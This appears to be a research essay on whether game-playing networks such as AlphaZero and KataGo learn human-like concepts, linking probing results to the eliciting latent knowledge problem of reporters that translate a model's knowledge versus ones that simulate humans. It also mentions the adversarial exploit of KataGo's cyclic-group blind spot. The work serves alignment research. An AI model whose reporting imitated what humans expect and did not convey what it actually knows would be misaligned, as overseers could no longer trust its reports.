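AlphaZero's concept of material is close to the best case for translation, because a linear probe can predict it well and anyone can label more positions by counting pieces. McGrath and colleagues conclude that people should expect to find understandable concepts in a broader range of systems. Mini (2022), in *Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, sees implications for Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, because AlphaZero arrived at fairly interpretable concepts without human data.

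The AlphaZero study also contains a small example of the difference between the two reporters. The labels for a position's total score came from Stockfish's formula, which is badly wrong in the middle of a queen exchange. A probe powerful enough to recompute the formula from the board would have matched every label, including the wrong ones, as a human simulator would. The sparse linear probe was too simple to do this. Where it differed most from the labels, it was probably reading AlphaZero's better evaluation, so a probe that matched them perfectly would have translated AlphaZero's knowledge less faithfully.

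For king safety and threats, a human word captures only part of the network's concept. AlphaZero's activations became worse at predicting Stockfish's threats score late in training, while its play was still improving. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) draw on the AlphaZero research and expect such differences even where humans and machines seem to share a concept. They recommend giving the machine's version a new name so that researchers do not assume it has the human meaning. Researchers might then call a probe's direction for king safety "king safety$_M$", with M for machine, until they find out where it differs from the human concept. Without that work, a report that "the king is unsafe" would often be right but would omit what the network evaluates differently.

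Naming a new idea helps people refer to it but doesn't explain it. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts learned from examples, without definitions. In *Challenge*, Filan (2021) set researchers the much harder task of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. One reply was that much of this knowledge could be a weighted sum of thousands of features, with no shorter description. If so, people could put some of a program's knowledge into words but would have to leave much of it as numbers.

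Even a perfect translation of KataGo's knowledge would mislead about cyclic groups. KataGo predicts a win with high confidence until shortly before it loses the group, so a direct translator would most likely report that the group is safe. Christiano and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the reporter. They define failure as giving a clearly wrong answer that the model's own knowledge contradicts, and they accept that a direct translator will also be wrong when the AI is mistaken. Here the mistake is in KataGo's own evaluation, so more honest reporting would not help.

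A human simulator would give the right answer about the loop, because a person can see from the board that the stones are doomed. Adding loops to the reporter's training labels would reward it for ignoring KataGo's judgement and reading the stones itself, which would make its answers more accurate but less faithful to that judgement.

One penalty that Christiano and colleagues considered relies on comparing a reporter's answers for nearly identical situations. Wang and colleagues' pairs of closed and broken loops allow a similar comparison. Such a comparison can reveal a mistake, but not whether it is in the reporter or in the model.

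Some layer of KataGo may evaluate the loop correctly without the value head using that evaluation. Leela Chess Zero provides a clearer example of unused knowledge. In some puzzles, its last layers override a correct solution from an earlier layer, so reading the earlier layer gives a better answer than the network's output. But Sandmann and colleagues identified these puzzles by comparing every layer with the known solution, and someone without the solution would not know which layer to believe.

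### Does the agreement come from the task or the test?

People devised the chess concepts on McGrath and colleagues' list, and Stockfish uses many of them because they help predict who will win. Any strong player's judgements should correlate with them, so finding them in AlphaZero may reveal little about how it evaluates positions. People also invented chess and adjusted its rules over centuries, which may have favoured ideas that people find natural.

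Some concepts, such as Stockfish's threats score, became harder to find as AlphaZero improved, which weakens this objection. Playing strength therefore doesn't guarantee a match with every useful human concept. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) makes a related distinction, and the results for Nim suggest that an agent can play well without recovering the exact regularities that perfect play requires.

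But the choice of test does limit what the results can show. Let $H$ be the set of human concepts on the list and $M$ the set of concepts the network uses. Probing estimates the first of these shares, while the second measures how human the network's thinking is:

$$\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|H\cap M|}{|M|}$$

Suppose the network uses 150 of 200 human concepts and has 1,000 concepts in total. It then uses 75 per cent of the human concepts, but they make up only 15 per cent of its own. Nobody knows the size of $M$ for AlphaZero, or even how best to count its concepts, and most of the recurring patterns in its later blocks remain unexplained. AlphaZero probably represents material because of the task itself, since its values for the pieces approached the textbook ones without anyone supplying them. The published list of its concepts looks so human because it comes from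 a test for human concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that machines' concepts will automatically become more like people's as the machines improve. They argue that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with human performance, but that superhuman machines are likely to widen it. The chess results somewhat support this, though only a few of the tested concepts faded as AlphaZero grew stronger.

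### A concept that is almost right

KataGo's error is awkward for the claim that natural concepts are discrete. The number of liberties of a group $G$ is the size of a set:

$$\Bigl|\bigcup_{i\in G} L_i\Bigr|$$

Here $L_i$ is the set of empty points next to stone $i$, and each point counts once however many stones it touches. Wu's proposed shortcut passes running totals from stone to stone and is easier to compute. With a correction for points that touch several neighbouring stones, it matches this count for any group without a loop.

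Nobody has confirmed that KataGo uses this shortcut. Either way, its judgement of which groups are safe agrees with the human one in nearly all games but differs on loops. Such a near miss should not occur if Wentworth's discreteness claim is right. Separately trained programs made the same mistake, so they converged on something other than the human concept. This is limited evidence about learners in general, because the programs had similar networks and training.

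Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that it predicts shared concepts only where the information matters to the learner. Large loops are very rare in self-play. Suppose they decide one game in 1,000, and the network is completely wrong about every position in that game, forecasting 1 when the result is −1. The squared error is then $(-1-1)^2 = 4$, which adds only $4/1{,}000 = 0.004$ to the average loss. By comparison, a network that always forecast 0 would have an average squared error of 1 if there were no draws. Replacing an approximation that takes little computation with the correct rule would therefore have reduced the training loss very little.

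This is a reasonable explanation of KataGo's error, but it weakens the hypothesis as a basis for translation. The islanders lack a concept of snow, whereas KataGo applies its concept of a safe group to loops and is confident in the wrong answer. People would most want to rely on shared concepts in unusual situations, where training gave the network little reason to get them right. If learners were strongly drawn to the human rule, one would also expect KataGo to learn it quickly with more practice on loops, but it did not.

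KataGo's weakness is still natural in one sense, because people can describe it in terms of surrounded groups and races to capture, and Pelrine could learn to exploit it. If KataGo's judgements had nothing in common with human concepts, its losses might have followed no pattern that a person could name.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique" one, under which a subject has only one natural set of concepts. The games support the weaker hypothesis, at least for material, but count against the stronger one, which would make translation easy. Freeborn (2026) proposes a similar middle position in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, called fractured understanding, in which networks often capture real regularities, but as separate pieces that work locally rather than as a few general principles. Leela Zero's separate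 ladder detectors for each direction fit this description well.

### Small worlds and missing labels

Board games are small, closed worlds with exact rules, while Wentworth's hypothesis is about the physical world, where noise wipes out most details over a distance. In Go, one stone in the far corner can decide a ladder, so a short summary of a distant area may leave out the detail that matters. A failure in Go is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than a failure with physical objects would be.

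But Go is also an unusually easy place to test a model's concepts, because the rules define a capture exactly and the final score depends on it. Many of the things people care about have no such definition. In Scientific American, Gleave argues that if researchers can't remove such a weakness in a domain as simple as Go, they are unlikely to patch similar problems in chatbots soon. The comparison is uncertain because chatbots may learn human concepts directly from the human writing they are trained on. The games show that a capable network can have a faulty concept, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

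The vault's camera can also show a false picture, whereas in chess and Go both players can see the whole board. People may still fail to see how the game will go with correct play.

The lack of labels is a more serious obstacle to using probes outside games. McGrath and colleagues could label any position with a formula, but the vault problem arises because people cannot label the difficult cases. Schut and colleagues avoided human labels by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with those it rejected, but this method works only where the search is right.

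Chess can be used to test translation beyond human judgement, because endgame tables give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces. An experimenter could train a reporter on endgames that amateurs judge correctly, then test it on endgames where the amateurs are wrong and the network is right. Answers that match the table would suggest that the reporter is translating the network's knowledge rather than imitating people, and answers that match the amateurs' would suggest the reverse.
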